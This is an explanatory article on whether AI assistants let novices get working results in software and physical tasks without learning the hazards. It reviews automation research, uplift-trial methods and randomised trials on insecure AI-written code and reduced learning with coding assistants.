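# Does AI help novices operate physical systems without the knowledge that keeps them safe?

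## Working results, hazard awareness and uplift trials

AI models such as chatbots and coding assistants now help people with no training write software, program robots and carry out laboratory procedures. A person who could not have finished such a task alone describes the goal in ordinary language, follows the AI's instructions and often gets a working result. People who trained in these fields learned not only the steps but also what can go wrong, what the early signs look like and how to prevent it. Do newcomers who work with AI learn this too, or do they get the result without it?

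A repaired room heater is a small example of the problem. Room heaters typically have two temperature controls. The thermostat switches the heating element on and off to hold the temperature the user has chosen. If a curtain falls across the heater or the thermostat sticks, the thermal cut-out opens the circuit before something catches fire. *Automatic electrical controls* (2018), a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission, notes that a cut-out "does not operate during normal operation of the appliance". Suppose a heater stops working and its owner, who has never repaired an appliance, gets it going again with a chatbot's help by wiring around the cut-out. The heater warms the room again, but the cut-out no longer protects against fire.

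The owner is a novice, a person without training or practice in the task, though perhaps skilled at other things. The warm room is a working result, an outcome that passes the visible test of success, such as code that runs or a robot that moves. The heater is an unsafe configuration, a setup that works but lacks a protection or exceeds a safe limit. The cut-out plays no part in normal running, so the owner can use the heater all winter without noticing anything wrong. If a coat slides onto the heater and somebody smells scorching and pulls the plug, that is a near-miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not, thanks to luck or a late intervention. If the owner bypassed the cut-out by accident, by putting a wire back in the wrong place, that is a silent error, a mistake that gives no sign when someone makes it and shows only later or under a special test.

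The owner lacked hazard awareness, which means knowing what can go wrong in a task, noticing the signs and knowing what prevents it. How much this matters depends on exposure, the number of occasions on which a person could have an accident or make a given mistake. If a heater runs for only one weekend a year, there are few occasions when a coat could fall on it while it is on.

### What experts know beyond the steps

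An electrician, too, would want the heater to run. Jens Rasmussen, who worked at a Danish atomic energy research laboratory, gave the best-known account of what else the electrician brings to the job. According to the blog post *From Rasmussen to Moylan* (2026), he had designed a reactor control room and studied how technicians trace faults in electronic circuits. He sorted skilled work into three levels of behaviour.

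Skill-based behaviour runs smoothly and without conscious attention, like riding a bicycle or tightening a screw until it feels right. Rule-based behaviour follows a stored if-then rule, which a person may have learned from experience or from someone else, as a cook learns a recipe. Knowledge-based behaviour is needed when no stored rule applies. The person has to state the goal and test possible plans against a mental model of how the thing works before acting.

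People can usually report the rules they follow, but they often cannot describe what their hands and eyes do at the skill level or which cues they rely on. This is the core of tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain by practice and find hard to put into words. An electrician may reject a connection because it feels loose but be unable to say how loose is too loose.

Rasmussen added that people can take the same reading in different ways. To an operator holding a flow steady, the needle of a flowmeter is a signal to track continuously. It becomes a sign when it triggers a rule, such as "if the valve is shut and the needle is not at zero, recalibrate the meter". If the needle is still off after recalibration, the operator has to treat it as a symbol and reason about the cause, which may be a leak. The heater's owner treated an open cut-out as a sign of a dead part to work around, whereas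 an electrician would treat it as a symbol and ask what had made the heater hot enough to open it.

Even professionals find it hard to move from following rules to reasoning. Rasmussen illustrated this with the testimony that operators of the Three Mile Island reactor gave to the US Congress after the 1979 accident. One said he had interpreted a gauge through the emergency procedure, which its writers had based on the accidents they anticipated. Another described the crew searching for the right procedure when nobody had written one for what was happening.

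On this scheme, a novice with a chatbot works from rules. The rules are often good, but the novice lacks both the practised skill of the level below and the mental model of the level above. The instructions are therefore adequate only until the situation differs from the one they were written for.

### What automation does to trained people

Engineers and psychologists studied people's reliance on machines long before chatbots. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote about operators of chemical plants, power stations and aircraft. She observed that designers automate what they can and leave people the tasks they could not work out how to automate. The operator then watches a machine that mostly runs itself, and takes over when something goes wrong. Taking over may require more skill than normal operation, and the operator has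 had less practice.

Her evidence on manual skill came from studies of operators moving a process from one level to another. Experienced operators did this smoothly with few adjustments, while inexperienced ones made the process swing around the target. These skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years watching automatic controls may perform like a beginner when taking over. That operator also cannot easily tell whether the swings come from a fault in the plant or from a clumsy correction.

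Knowledge of the process fades too, and Bainbridge argued that people develop it only by using it and getting feedback on whether it worked. Classroom teaching without practical exercises gives people facts they mostly will not understand or remember. She doubted that written procedures could substitute for this knowledge, since they cannot cover every possibility and somebody has to notice the gaps. She wrote that operators who follow a computer's advice react more slowly than people who generate the actions themselves, and get "no practice in being 'intelligent'".

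Two more of her points apply to silent errors. First, automatic control can hide a developing failure by compensating for it, so nobody sees the trend until it is too late to correct. Her remedy was that automatic systems "should fail obviously". Second, if a computer is used because human judgement was not good enough, a person will struggle to check its decisions, because it is unclear on what grounds they should accept or reject them.

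*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, reviews experiments on how people check automated systems. Complacency here means monitoring a system less closely than it requires. The review found that it occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. Automation bias means giving a decision aid's output too much weight against other evidence. It leads people to miss problems the aid did not flag (errors of omission) and to act on its wrong advice (errors of commission). Parasuraman and Manzey treated complacency and automation bias as overlapping results of how people allocate attention. They found both in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that simple practice does not cure complacency and that training or instructions do not prevent automation bias.

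This last finding shows that both experts and novices over-rely on AI, meaning they accept its output without the checking it needs. But over-reliance takes different forms in the two groups. An electrician who skims a chatbot's wiring advice could have caught a mistake by reading more carefully, while the heater's owner might study the same advice for an hour and still miss it.

Unlike today's novices, the operators in these studies had been trained, and the worry was that they would lose their skills. Bainbridge reported a concern that the first automated plants were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. A novice with an AI model resembles those later generations. The novice has no skill to lose, and may have little occasion to acquire any if the instructions work the first time. The novice also usually lacks the safeguards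 of a power station, which has alarms, interlocks and a supervisor to call, and where engineers decided in advance which faults should shut it down. A novice working at home has to design and inspect the system as well as operate it.

### How an uplift trial works

None of this shows how AI models affect novices, because the machines Bainbridge described could not explain a cut-out to anyone who asked. To find out, researchers need to measure uplift, the difference in performance between people with access to an AI model and comparable people without it. An uplift trial does this by randomly assigning people to work with or without AI and comparing their results.

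*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists several competing senses of "uplift". The research institute RAND has used it for any gain in human performance from AI access, the British government's AI safety institute for help with harmful tasks, and OpenAI for improvement between versions of a model. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, call "human uplift study" a misnomer because "uplift" suggests a gain, and some of these studies find that AI does not improve performance.

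Random assignment decides who gets the AI, so the two groups, called arms, differ at the start only by chance. A large enough difference at the end is therefore evidence of the AI's effect. Simply comparing people who use chatbots for repairs with people who do not could mislead, because the chatbot users might be handier, or more reckless, to begin with.

The result of an uplift trial depends on what the control group, which works without AI, has instead. Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had run such studies and found that some control groups get basic internet search, while others get human experts or different software. An AI model might look helpful if the control group has nothing to consult, but useless if it has a good repair forum, where other people volunteer warnings.

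Chatbots also cause problems for the method that drugs do not. One interviewee expected more cheating than in a clinical trial, because control-group patients can rarely get the drug, whereas anyone with internet access can open a chatbot. Participants know whether they are using AI, so their expectations may affect how they work, although whoever inspects the finished heaters need not know which group built each one. The model may change without notice during the study. People equally new to a task may also differ widely in how well they use AI.

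A trial's usefulness also depends on its outcome measure, which is what the researchers count. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns that a real causal effect on a badly chosen outcome is "a credible answer to the wrong question". A trial that counted how many heaters got warm would measure uplift in working results but give no information about cut-outs. If it ended as soon as the heater came on, it would also miss every error that shows only later.

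Many trials report their findings as a risk ratio, which is the share of people in the AI arm with a given outcome divided by the share in the control arm. A ratio of 1 means no difference. Suppose 100 novices in a trial each try to repair a heater, 50 with AI and 50 without.

| Outcome | With AI | Without AI | Risk ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heater warms the room | 40 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 2.0 | 1.4 to 2.9 |
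| Heater warms the room, cut-out bypassed | 12 of 50 | 6 of 50 | 2.0 | 0.8 to 4.9 |

Both ratios are 2, but they are not equally certain. The 95% confidence interval is the range of true ratios reasonably compatible with the data; if researchers repeated the trial many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true ratio. Its width depends heavily on the number of events. For the bypassed cut-outs, the standard error of the ratio's logarithm is √(1/12 − 1/50 + 1/6 − 1/50), or about 0.46. The logarithm of 2 is 0.69. Going 1.96 standard errors to either side gives −0.21 and 1.59, and converting back from logarithms gives an interval of 0.8 to 4.9.

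The trial shows that AI helps people get heaters running. Its result for bypassed cut-outs is compatible with anything from a slight reduction to nearly five times as many. The interval includes 1, but the trial was too small to conclude that AI has no effect on safety. With the same percentages, each arm would need about 85 people for the interval to exclude 1. The studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had a median of 110 participants in total, or 55 per arm if split equally between two arms. Small trials that do detect an effect also tend to exaggerate it.

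*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that uplift studies should describe how AI changes people's behaviour, including how novices react to errors, rather than aim for statistical power. This is reasonable when nobody yet knows which errors to count. Watching a few people closely can show how they come to bypass a safety cut-out, but it gives a poor estimate of how often people do so.

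In the invented example, 12 of the 40 working heaters in the AI arm were unsafe, as were 6 of the 20 in the control arm, or 30% in each. The AI arm produced twice as many dangerous heaters, but a working heater was no more likely to be dangerous. A fire brigade would care about the number of dangerous heaters. The percentage is more relevant to hazard awareness, but comparing it between arms loses the benefit of random assignment, because the people who succeed with AI probably include some who would have failed alone. Ratios also leave out the starting level, and a doubled risk is still tiny if it started at one in a million.

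### Two expectations

AI may let people get a system working without learning its hazards. Getting a heater, a program or a laboratory procedure to work used to be hard enough that anyone who managed it had usually met some of the dangers on the way. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes expertise as a natural barrier to hazardous experiments, and argues that it can now be "externalized to a general-purpose model". If Bainbridge was right that working knowledge comes only from use and feedback, a novice who succeeds by following instructions will have less of it than one who struggled, and may not notice the gap until something goes wrong.

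The rival expectation is that a model supplying the expertise can also supply much of the knowledge of hazards, on demand and in plain words, when the novice needs it. On this view, people need not memorise the hazards any more than they need to memorise a safety manual, provided that the information reaches them in time. The proper comparison is with the same novice working without AI, who might have bypassed the cut-out anyway after watching a video for ten minutes.

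The weak point of advice on demand is that the novice has to ask for it. Bainbridge cites four things a computer can give advice about: underlying causes, relative importance, the alternative actions available, and how to carry an action out. The owner who asks how to get a heater running again wants advice on carrying out an action, but the danger lies in the underlying cause. Asking what the cut-out is for requires some suspicion that it matters, and that suspicion already involves some hazard awareness. Otherwise the model has to give the warning unasked, and the novice has to act on it.

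Both expectations could hold for different hazards. A chatbot can pass on a rule such as "never bypass a thermal cut-out" as well as an electrician can, because the rule fits in a sentence. The feel of a slightly loose connection is harder to convey, and if Rasmussen's levels are a fair guide, AI help should fall furthest short on hazards like this.

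## Security flaws in code written with an AI assistant

Advice on demand ought to work well in software, because most rules of secure programming are short, such as "never build a database command by pasting in whatever the user typed". Security flaws are also silent errors. A login page that stores passwords unprotected logs people in just as well as one that scrambles them first, so its author may not discover the flaw until the passwords are stolen.

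### The Stanford experiment

Perry, Srivastava and colleagues ran an early randomised test of this at Stanford University, reported in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022). They recruited 54 people, of whom 47 showed they could read a simple loop and finished the study. Two thirds were undergraduates, 19% were graduate students and 15% wrote code professionally. They all knew some programming, but 33 of the 47 had never taken a security class, so most were novices at security.

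The researchers randomly assigned 33 people to work with an AI assistant and 14 to work without one. They made the assisted group larger because they also wanted to study how people used the tool. The assistant ran on codex-davinci-002, a 2022 OpenAI model that continued whatever code or text a person gave it. Both groups could search the web and had up to two hours.

Three tasks were in Python: encrypting and decrypting a message, digitally signing a message, and opening a file only if it was inside a permitted folder. The fourth, in JavaScript, was to add a name and an age to a database. The fifth, in C, was to turn a number into text with commas, so that 7000000 became "7,000,000". The researchers dropped a sixth task after finding its wording too vague.

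They then graded every answer for both correctness and security. Encryption counted as correct if it could recover messages of any length, and as secure only if it also used a sound method and let the recipient detect tampering. An easily broken cipher could therefore count as correct but insecure. The folder task was awkward to grade because its instructions included a safety requirement. The researchers treated opening the permitted files as correctness and blocking access to everything else as security.

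| Task | Correct, with AI | Correct, without | Secure, with AI | Secure, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt | 67% | 79% | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message | 55% | 64% | 3% | 21% |
| Open files in one folder only | 45% | 36% | 12% | 29% |
| Add a database entry | 52% | 64% | 36% | 50% |
| Number with commas (C) | 15% | 21% | 21% | 14% |

The table counts only fully correct and fully secure answers. The group with the AI assistant did worse on security in every task except the one in C. It also produced no more working code overall, so the 2022 assistant did not provide the gain in working results that makes the safety question pressing.

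Of the 22 assisted participants whose encryption worked, 12 had used an insecure method, compared with 1 of 11 in the control group. All 12 of the assisted group's insecure programs would pass a test that encrypts a message and then decrypts it.

The assistant tended to produce code that handled the ordinary case. In the folder task, it often checked that a file's address began with the permitted folder's name, but such an address can still lead outside that folder. For signatures, it often picked a software library whose documentation warned that it was insecure. Most people who got the folder task right already knew about the problem or came across it while searching the web, which can turn up warnings people weren't looking for. Perry and colleagues suspect that the assisted group searched the web less.

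Long programming experience did not reliably prevent security flaws. One participant, who had been programming for 44 years, ran the assistant's signing code, added a missing library, tested that it worked and submitted it with the security flaw still in it. Another, who had been programming for 48 years and had taken a security class, submitted encryption code without the tag that reveals tampering, because the assistant's code had not returned one.

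The control arm had only 14 people, so each person changes its percentages by about seven points. The paper's text and results table give different figures for how many of them left their database open to malicious input; one gives 7% (one person) and the other 21% (three people). The assisted arm's figure was 36%, and the difference is statistically significant only against the lower number. When the researchers pooled the five tasks and adjusted for background, the odds of a secure answer with AI were about half the odds without it (e^−0.63 ≈ 0.53), though the result fell just short of the usual significance threshold (p = 0.056). Never having taken a security class was associated with almost the same reduction in odds (a ratio of 0.52). The direction of the AI effect is fairly consistent across tasks, but its size is uncertain.

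### Confidence and checking

For each task, participants also rated how much they agreed with the statement "I think I solved this task securely". The average rating was higher in the group with the assistant on all five tasks, even though that group's answers were mostly less secure. Because this comparison is between randomly assigned groups, it is decent evidence that the assistant itself raised people's confidence.

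The paper also compares self-ratings among only the people whose answers were insecure. For encryption, those with the assistant rated themselves 3.5 on average, and those without it 2.0. This gap is weak evidence of a difference in hazard awareness, because only two people without the assistant had insecure encryption answers.

One participant who was weak in JavaScript "trusted the machine to know more than I did". Participants who trusted the assistant less did better. In the folder task, assisted participants with secure solutions rated their trust in the assistant's security at 1.5 on average, against 4.0 for those with insecure solutions. Participants with secure solutions also reworked the assistant's output more, and about 87% of secure answers differed substantially from anything it had produced. People who used its last output as their next request often ended up with insecure code.

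Some participants adjusted the model's "temperature", a setting that makes its output more or less varied. In the encryption task, 20% of them gave insecure answers, compared with 70% of those who left it alone. The setting itself may matter, but people comfortable changing it are probably already better programmers. The researchers did not randomly assign participants to be sceptical, so the trial cannot show that telling novices to distrust the assistant would help, and novices who distrust a piece of code still have to know what to change.

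### A smaller effect in C

Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022), in *Lost at C*, found much less to worry about. They gave 58 people, nearly all of them computer science students, two weeks to write 11 functions for a shopping-list program in C. C programmers manage the computer's memory by hand, and a mistake can let an attacker overwrite it. Half the participants had an assistant that suggested the next lines as they typed, using a less powerful OpenAI model than the one in the Stanford study. Three of the researchers spent about 22 hours reading the submissions together, without knowing which group each came from.

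The researchers used a non-inferiority test, which medical researchers use for side effects. They tested whether they could rule out that the group with the AI assistant did worse by more than a tolerable margin, here 10%, whereas an ordinary test checks whether two groups differ. For severe flaws per line of code, they could rule this out among functions that compiled (p = 0.04), but the result narrowly missed the threshold among functions that also passed the basic tests (p = 0.06). They admit that 10% is a judgement and invite others to try different margins.

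As with the heaters, the comparison depends on the denominator. The assisted students had somewhat fewer severe flaws per line of code than the unassisted students, but slightly more per function that passed the tests, 2.24 against 2.14. Their apparently finished code contained 278 severe flaws in total, against 180, mainly because they got more functions to pass, 124 against 84.

Several differences could explain why the Stanford result was worse. The students in *Lost at C* had two weeks instead of two hours, and most had written C before. The task itself probably matters most. In C, almost every line that touches memory can introduce a mistake, and students with the assistant still wrote about 60% of their code by hand. That part contained 63% of their flaws, so a suggested line was about as risky as a handwritten one. Security in the Stanford tasks often depended on a single choice, such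 as which cipher or library to use, and someone who accepted the assistant's code also accepted that choice. The Stanford trial's own C task fits this explanation, since nobody used the assistant's output directly and it was the only task where the assisted group did not do clearly worse.

### Trials with later models

*The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (Jost, Horstmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial with 159 developers hired through the freelancing platform Upwork. The researchers asked them to build the registration, login and link-management functions of a small website in Python, and told them all to pay attention to security. A third worked without AI, a third with the free version of Google's Gemini and a third with the paid version. Working submissions earned a point for each of five well-known weaknesses they avoided.

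Security scores averaged 1.81 points without AI, 2.07 with free Gemini and 2.26 with paid Gemini. The differences were not statistically significant, but they ran in the opposite direction from Stanford's. Most of the gain came from safer password storage. About 40% of the working submissions in the control arm stored passwords insecurely, compared with 17% and 20% in the Gemini arms. In all three arms, more than 90% left the site open to cross-site request forgery, in which another website sends commands in the name of a logged-in user. Only four developers reported taking any measure against it.

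The breakdown by security experience is the closest thing in these trials to a comparison of novices and experts.

| Average security score (out of 5) | No AI | Free Gemini | Paid Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| No security experience | 1.80 | 2.12 | 2.68 |
| Some security experience | 1.81 | 2.04 | 2.00 |

The security novices did not show the penalty found in the Stanford study, and Gemini may have helped them. The more experienced group gained little. However, each cell in the table represents only 17 to 31 people, and the researchers did not test whether Gemini's effect differed between the two groups. Participants could also count as experienced after just one course, and the two groups did equally well without AI.

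Years of programming experience were a better predictor of secure code. About five more years raised the odds of avoiding a given weakness by 43% according to the paper's text, or 23% according to its table. Some of the experienced programmers described catching Gemini's mistakes. One reported that Gemini's first version of the login code stored passwords as plain text.

Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, tested 44 professional developers. Each did one task with the coding assistant GitHub Copilot and another without AI. The harder task was to let a desktop program count a user's unread Gmail messages through OAuth, which gives a program access to an account without sharing the password. With Copilot, 20 of 22 developers got this working, in 23 minutes on average, compared with 10 of 22 without AI, in 62 minutes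 on average.

No program was fully secure in either condition, although the developers knew that the researchers would grade security. Copilot therefore doubled the number of working but insecure programs, while the proportion that were insecure stayed at 100%. This strict pass/fail measure could not have detected any harm from Copilot, because every program written without it also failed. The number of individual mistakes was slightly lower with Copilot, but the difference was not statistically significant.

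In the easier task, opening an encrypted connection to a server, security depended heavily on defaults. The software library checked the server's certificate by default, and 41 of the 44 developers left that check on. Checking that the certificate belonged to the intended server required an extra step, which none of them added. A developer who knew about neither check would have had the first protection but not the second.

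In trials with models newer than those of 2022, developers still mostly thought their code was safer than it was. This was true with and without AI, so the trials do not clearly tie overconfidence to AI. On the OAuth task, five developers without Copilot and two with it admitted that their program was insecure, a difference that could easily be chance. In the Gemini trial, developers rated the security of their code at 5.23 out of 7 without AI and at 5.41 and 5.48 with it, but on average they avoided about two of the five weaknesses.

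### Asking for the missing protection

The assistant could give security advice when asked, but only two of the 44 developers in the Copilot study deliberately raised security with it. One of the two asked it to review working code, received advice on storing credentials safely, and finished the task without following that advice.

Mousavi and colleagues then continued 38 saved conversations between the developers and Copilot by asking it to improve the code according to best security practice. For the encrypted connection, Copilot corrected 13 of 14 cases in which the code allowed an outdated protocol and added 42% of the missing server-name checks. For OAuth, it still overlooked three protections that every program lacked. Copilot could therefore supply some of the missing knowledge when asked, but a novice who asked about the OAuth code would have been falsely reassured.

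Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026), in *The AI tool can't make it any worse*, also found that convenience came before security in password storage with AI assistants, though explicit instructions could reverse this. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), which drew on interviews and observed coding sessions with 15 professional engineers, found that assistants produce plausible code with security gaps unless someone directs them otherwise. Such gaps also appear with no person involved, as in BaxBench, a test in which models write the server side of whole applications. Roughly half of the programs that worked were open to attack, according to *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026).

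The later trials no longer reflect current tools. Copilot ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and newer models may include more of these protections without being asked. The trials also provide little evidence about people who cannot program at all, since the Gemini and Copilot studies required Python skills or a year of Java. *Vibe Coding in Software Development* (2026), a review of work on making software by describing it to an AI model, does not fill this gap. Of the 144 sources it examined on audiences and tasks, 78% addressed novices or non-programmers, but the review could report no finding on how these groups' results differ from experts'.

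The nearest evidence is *From Prompting to Verification* (2026), which surveyed 162 non-coders, novices and professionals. The three groups had broadly similar views of the quality of AI-written code but checked it in different ways.

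## What programmers learn when AI helps with an unfamiliar library

The security trials assessed finished code but not how well the programmers understood it. Checking an assistant's work requires some understanding of it, which *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) measured directly. Shen and Tamkin gave programmers a software library that was new to them, let half of them use AI, and then quizzed everyone without it. Tamkin works at Anthropic and Shen did the research on a fellowship there, so the unflattering result came from a company that sells coding assistants, though the assistant in the trial ran on a competitor's model, GPT-4o.

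### The Trio experiment

The library was Trio, which helps Python programs run several tasks at once, such as requesting many records without waiting for each to arrive. The 52 participants came from a crowd-work platform and received $150 each. All had used Python for more than a year, wrote it at least weekly and had tried AI assistants, but none had used Trio. They were novices only at the library, since more than half had been coding for seven years or longer.

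Everyone did a short warm-up exercise without AI, then had 35 minutes for two Trio tasks. The first was to write a timer that printed each passing second while other functions ran, and the second was to fetch records and handle missing ones. Both groups had written instructions and web search. The AI group also had a chat assistant that had access to their code and could write a complete, correct answer on request. The researchers told everyone to work as fast as they could.

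Participants then took a 25-minute quiz, for which they were not allowed to use AI. Its 14 questions, worth 27 points in total, asked them to find faults in code, work out what code does or explain a concept. Shen and Tamkin left out questions on writing code because syntax errors are easy to fix with an AI model or a web search. They also recorded participants' screens, since about a third of the control group in their first pilot had used AI anyway.

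| Outcome | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average time on the tasks | about 23 min | about 25 min |
| Finished the second task in time | 26 of 26 | 22 of 26 |
| Errors met while coding (median) | 1 | 3 |
| Average quiz score | 50% | 67% |

The difference in time could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39). The p-value implies an interval from roughly seven minutes saved with AI to three minutes lost. The quiz gap of 0.74 standard deviations is much less likely to be due to chance (p = 0.01). A standard deviation measures how widely scores vary within each group.

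The quiz averages come from Anthropic's published summary. The paper reports a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points, not the 17 it states. With 26 people per group, the 95% interval for the gap is about 1 to 7 points, so the true loss could be slight or as large as a quarter of the quiz's points. In a pilot with 20 people, the gap was 1.7 standard deviations, more than twice as large as in the main study.

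### Errors as lessons

The gap was widest on the debugging questions and narrowest on those about reading code. Shen and Tamkin did not plan this breakdown in advance and show it only as a chart, so it is more a hypothesis than a finding. The debugging gap matters because debugging is how programmers notice that something is wrong and work out why.

The researchers think this is because the control group had more practice. Only two of the 12 people who finished both tasks without an error worked without AI. The control group also met more of the errors specific to this kind of programming. For example, if a programmer calls a function but forgets the word "await", Python prepares the job without running it, prints a warning and carries on. Puzzling over that warning once will probably help a programmer recognise it next time, but a programmer whose assistant put "await" in the right place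 may not know that the mistake exists.

This is some of the best evidence for the first expectation, that people used to encounter the dangers while getting something to work, but it is indirect because nobody randomly assigned participants to encounter more errors. The blog post *Reviewing "How AI Impacts Skill Formation"* objects that if errors taught people, the participants who went back and forth with the assistant over faulty code should have done well, yet they took the longest and scored the lowest. But those participants handed their errors to the assistant, and people may learn from finding the cause of an error rather than from seeing the error message.

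### Six ways of using the assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched the recordings and sorted 24 of the 26 people in the AI arm into six patterns.

| What people did | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had the AI repeatedly fix or check code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
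| Had the AI write code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

Weighted by size, the three lower-scoring groups averaged 33% and the three higher-scoring groups averaged 69%. The higher average was about the same as that of people without AI, so the loss was confined to about half of the people given AI. Those who asked only about concepts ran into many errors, fixed them on their own and still finished sooner than the average for people without AI.

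The first and fourth groups can look almost identical on screen. Both got their code from the assistant, but the fourth then asked follow-up questions about it. People who retyped the assistant's code by hand did not do noticeably better on the quiz than people who pasted it, and they took about as long as the control group.

Each group had only two to seven people, so a few different participants could have changed its score substantially. People also chose how to work, so those who asked about concepts may already have been better programmers. The trial shows that people can use AI and still understand the library, but not that telling novices to ask more questions would help them understand it.

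### From a quiz to safety

Some of the quiz questions came close to testing hazard awareness. One was about what happens to a parent task when a job it started fails and nothing handles the error. But people answering a debugging question know there is a bug to find. Outside a quiz, they have to suspect one first, and they may be able to ask an AI model for help. A low score therefore shows that people would be poor at catching a fault unaided, but not how many faults they would let through at work.

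Critics also doubt that the control group worked under realistic conditions. *Reviewing "How AI Impacts Skill Formation"* argues that the group lacked ordinary aids such as code completion, so the trial compared having tools with having none. In one pilot, people without AI had lost time on basic Python syntax, and the researchers added syntax hints for the main study. Poor tools could explain why the control group worked slowly, but they do not obviously explain why it scored better on the quiz. The group may have had to learn more than it would have with its usual tools, in which case AI would reduce learning less in everyday work than it did in the trial.

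The time pressure probably encouraged delegation too. One person in the AI group wrote that they had wanted to understand Trio much better but knew they would not have time. Graham Lee's *Opinionated Read* points out that a test taken minutes after a task measures recall, which may not last or amount to skill. Lee also suggests that AI made the least experienced programmers faster without making them learn less, but only four participants had less than four years of coding experience, which is far too few to tell.

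### Tests with students

A later trial addresses two of these doubts, about delay and experience. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, Bergh, Vassar and colleagues (2026) gave three introductory exercises in C to 55 computer science undergraduates, most of whom had programmed for two years or less. Those with ChatGPT scored 89% on the exercises, against 69% for those with ordinary web search. But on questions about the work they had just done, the ChatGPT group scored 41% and the search group 53%. Two days later the scores were 39% and 52%.

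Both groups forgot at about the same rate, which suggests that the ChatGPT group had learned less to begin with. After two days, 12 of its 29 members could not recall any of the code they had submitted, compared with 1 of 26 in the search group. The ChatGPT group also spent less time on the exercises, about 16 minutes compared with 24 for the search group, which may explain some of the difference. The questions tested memory and general concepts, so the results support Shen and Tamkin's broad finding but not their specific one about debugging.

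Newer tools, such as coding agents that edit the user's files directly, leave the user even less to do. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 students to build a variant of noughts and crosses as a web page, some with an agent and others with a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets. No group worked without AI. The agent's users built better pages faster, but scored much lower, by more than 0.8 standard deviations overall, on questions about their own code, such as which functions it contained or what a passage was for.

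With the agent, students who knew little about web programming made pages as accurate as those of students who knew a lot, but they understood their pages less. A teacher or employer could not have told the two groups apart from the pages alone. The students then had to add features without the agent. Those who had used it earlier did about as well as those who hadn't, apparently because their better starting code made up for their weaker understanding of it.

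Other studies found that AI neither improved nor reduced understanding. Bassner and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich compared students who worked without AI, with a general chatbot, or with an AI tutor that gave hints but withheld solutions. According to *Knowledge Markers* (2026), both AI groups scored better on the exercise and felt less frustrated, but learned and understood no more than the group without AI. Similarly, *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025) reports that programmers who used GitHub Copilot to change unfamiliar code worked faster, but their comprehension did not improve to match.

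*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten studies of programming education with 1,069 participants. When the final exam barred AI, students who had learned with it did about as well as those who had not, with a difference of −0.06 standard deviations and an interval from −0.36 to 0.24. When the exam allowed AI, they did 0.76 standard deviations better. Most of these studies followed courses over weeks, so students had lectures and other chances to catch up that are missing from a single hour with an assistant or a home project that works the first time. Six of the ten studies also lacked full random assignment, so the average is a weak reason to dismiss the losses in the trials.

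### When the AI teaches

AI can help people learn when it is used to teach. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) tested 2,383 people on questions like those in the GRE, an American graduate admissions exam, before and after an hour of either tutoring or unrelated videos. On the unaided second test, people with an AI tutor gained 6.15 percentage points more than those who watched videos (95% interval 4.08 to 8.21), or about two more correct answers out of 27. This shows that AI tutoring beats no teaching, but not that it beats an hour of working through problems alone. Overall, the AI tutors did as well as human tutors.

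The LearnLM team at Google and the education company Eedi reported a similar result in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025). In a trial of 165 British secondary school pupils, those who received AI-drafted maths tutoring did at least as well as those with human tutors. Human tutors checked every AI draft before it was sent, but approved about three quarters with almost no changes.

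How much people learn with AI seems to depend on whether they or the AI do the exercise. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews two trials with opposite results. In one, about a thousand high-school students practised maths with a standard GPT-4 chatbot. Their practice scores rose by 48%, but they later scored 17% lower on an unaided exam than students who had no AI. In the other, 968 people practised empathic conversation themselves while an AI assessed and coached them, and they improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most of the measured skills. The skills differ too much for a direct comparison, but the contrast resembles the one between participants who had the assistant write their Trio code and those who asked it about concepts.

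Making help less convenient might lead people to do more themselves. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a logic-puzzle experiment in which people's scores improved by 1.95 without AI, 1.66 when AI help was expensive and 1.32 when it was cheap. The evidence is weak, because even the largest difference was not statistically significant at the usual threshold.

### Knowing that something is missing

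Many participants noticed that they had learned less. In the Trio trial, participants who used AI rated their learning lower than the control group did, and one wrote of feeling "lazy". Students who used the coding agent also rated their understanding of their code lower. This is more encouraging than the overconfidence in the security trials, but programmers can sense generally that they don't understand a program without knowing which parts are dangerous.

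The students who had used the agent still preferred it for future work. One admitted to rarely reviewing its changes, despite expecting this to be harmful in the long run. Another student, who had used the limited chatbot, saw its value for learning but questioned why they should learn any of this when an AI could build the page.

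## Apps published by people who cannot read their own code

Many people already let an AI build their apps. In February 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined the term "vibe coding" for accepting AI-written code with little inspection or understanding. The term soon widened to cover most software made by describing it in ordinary language (Jha, Anand and colleagues, *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy*, 2026). A person types what the app should do, tries the result, asks for changes and presses a button to publish it.

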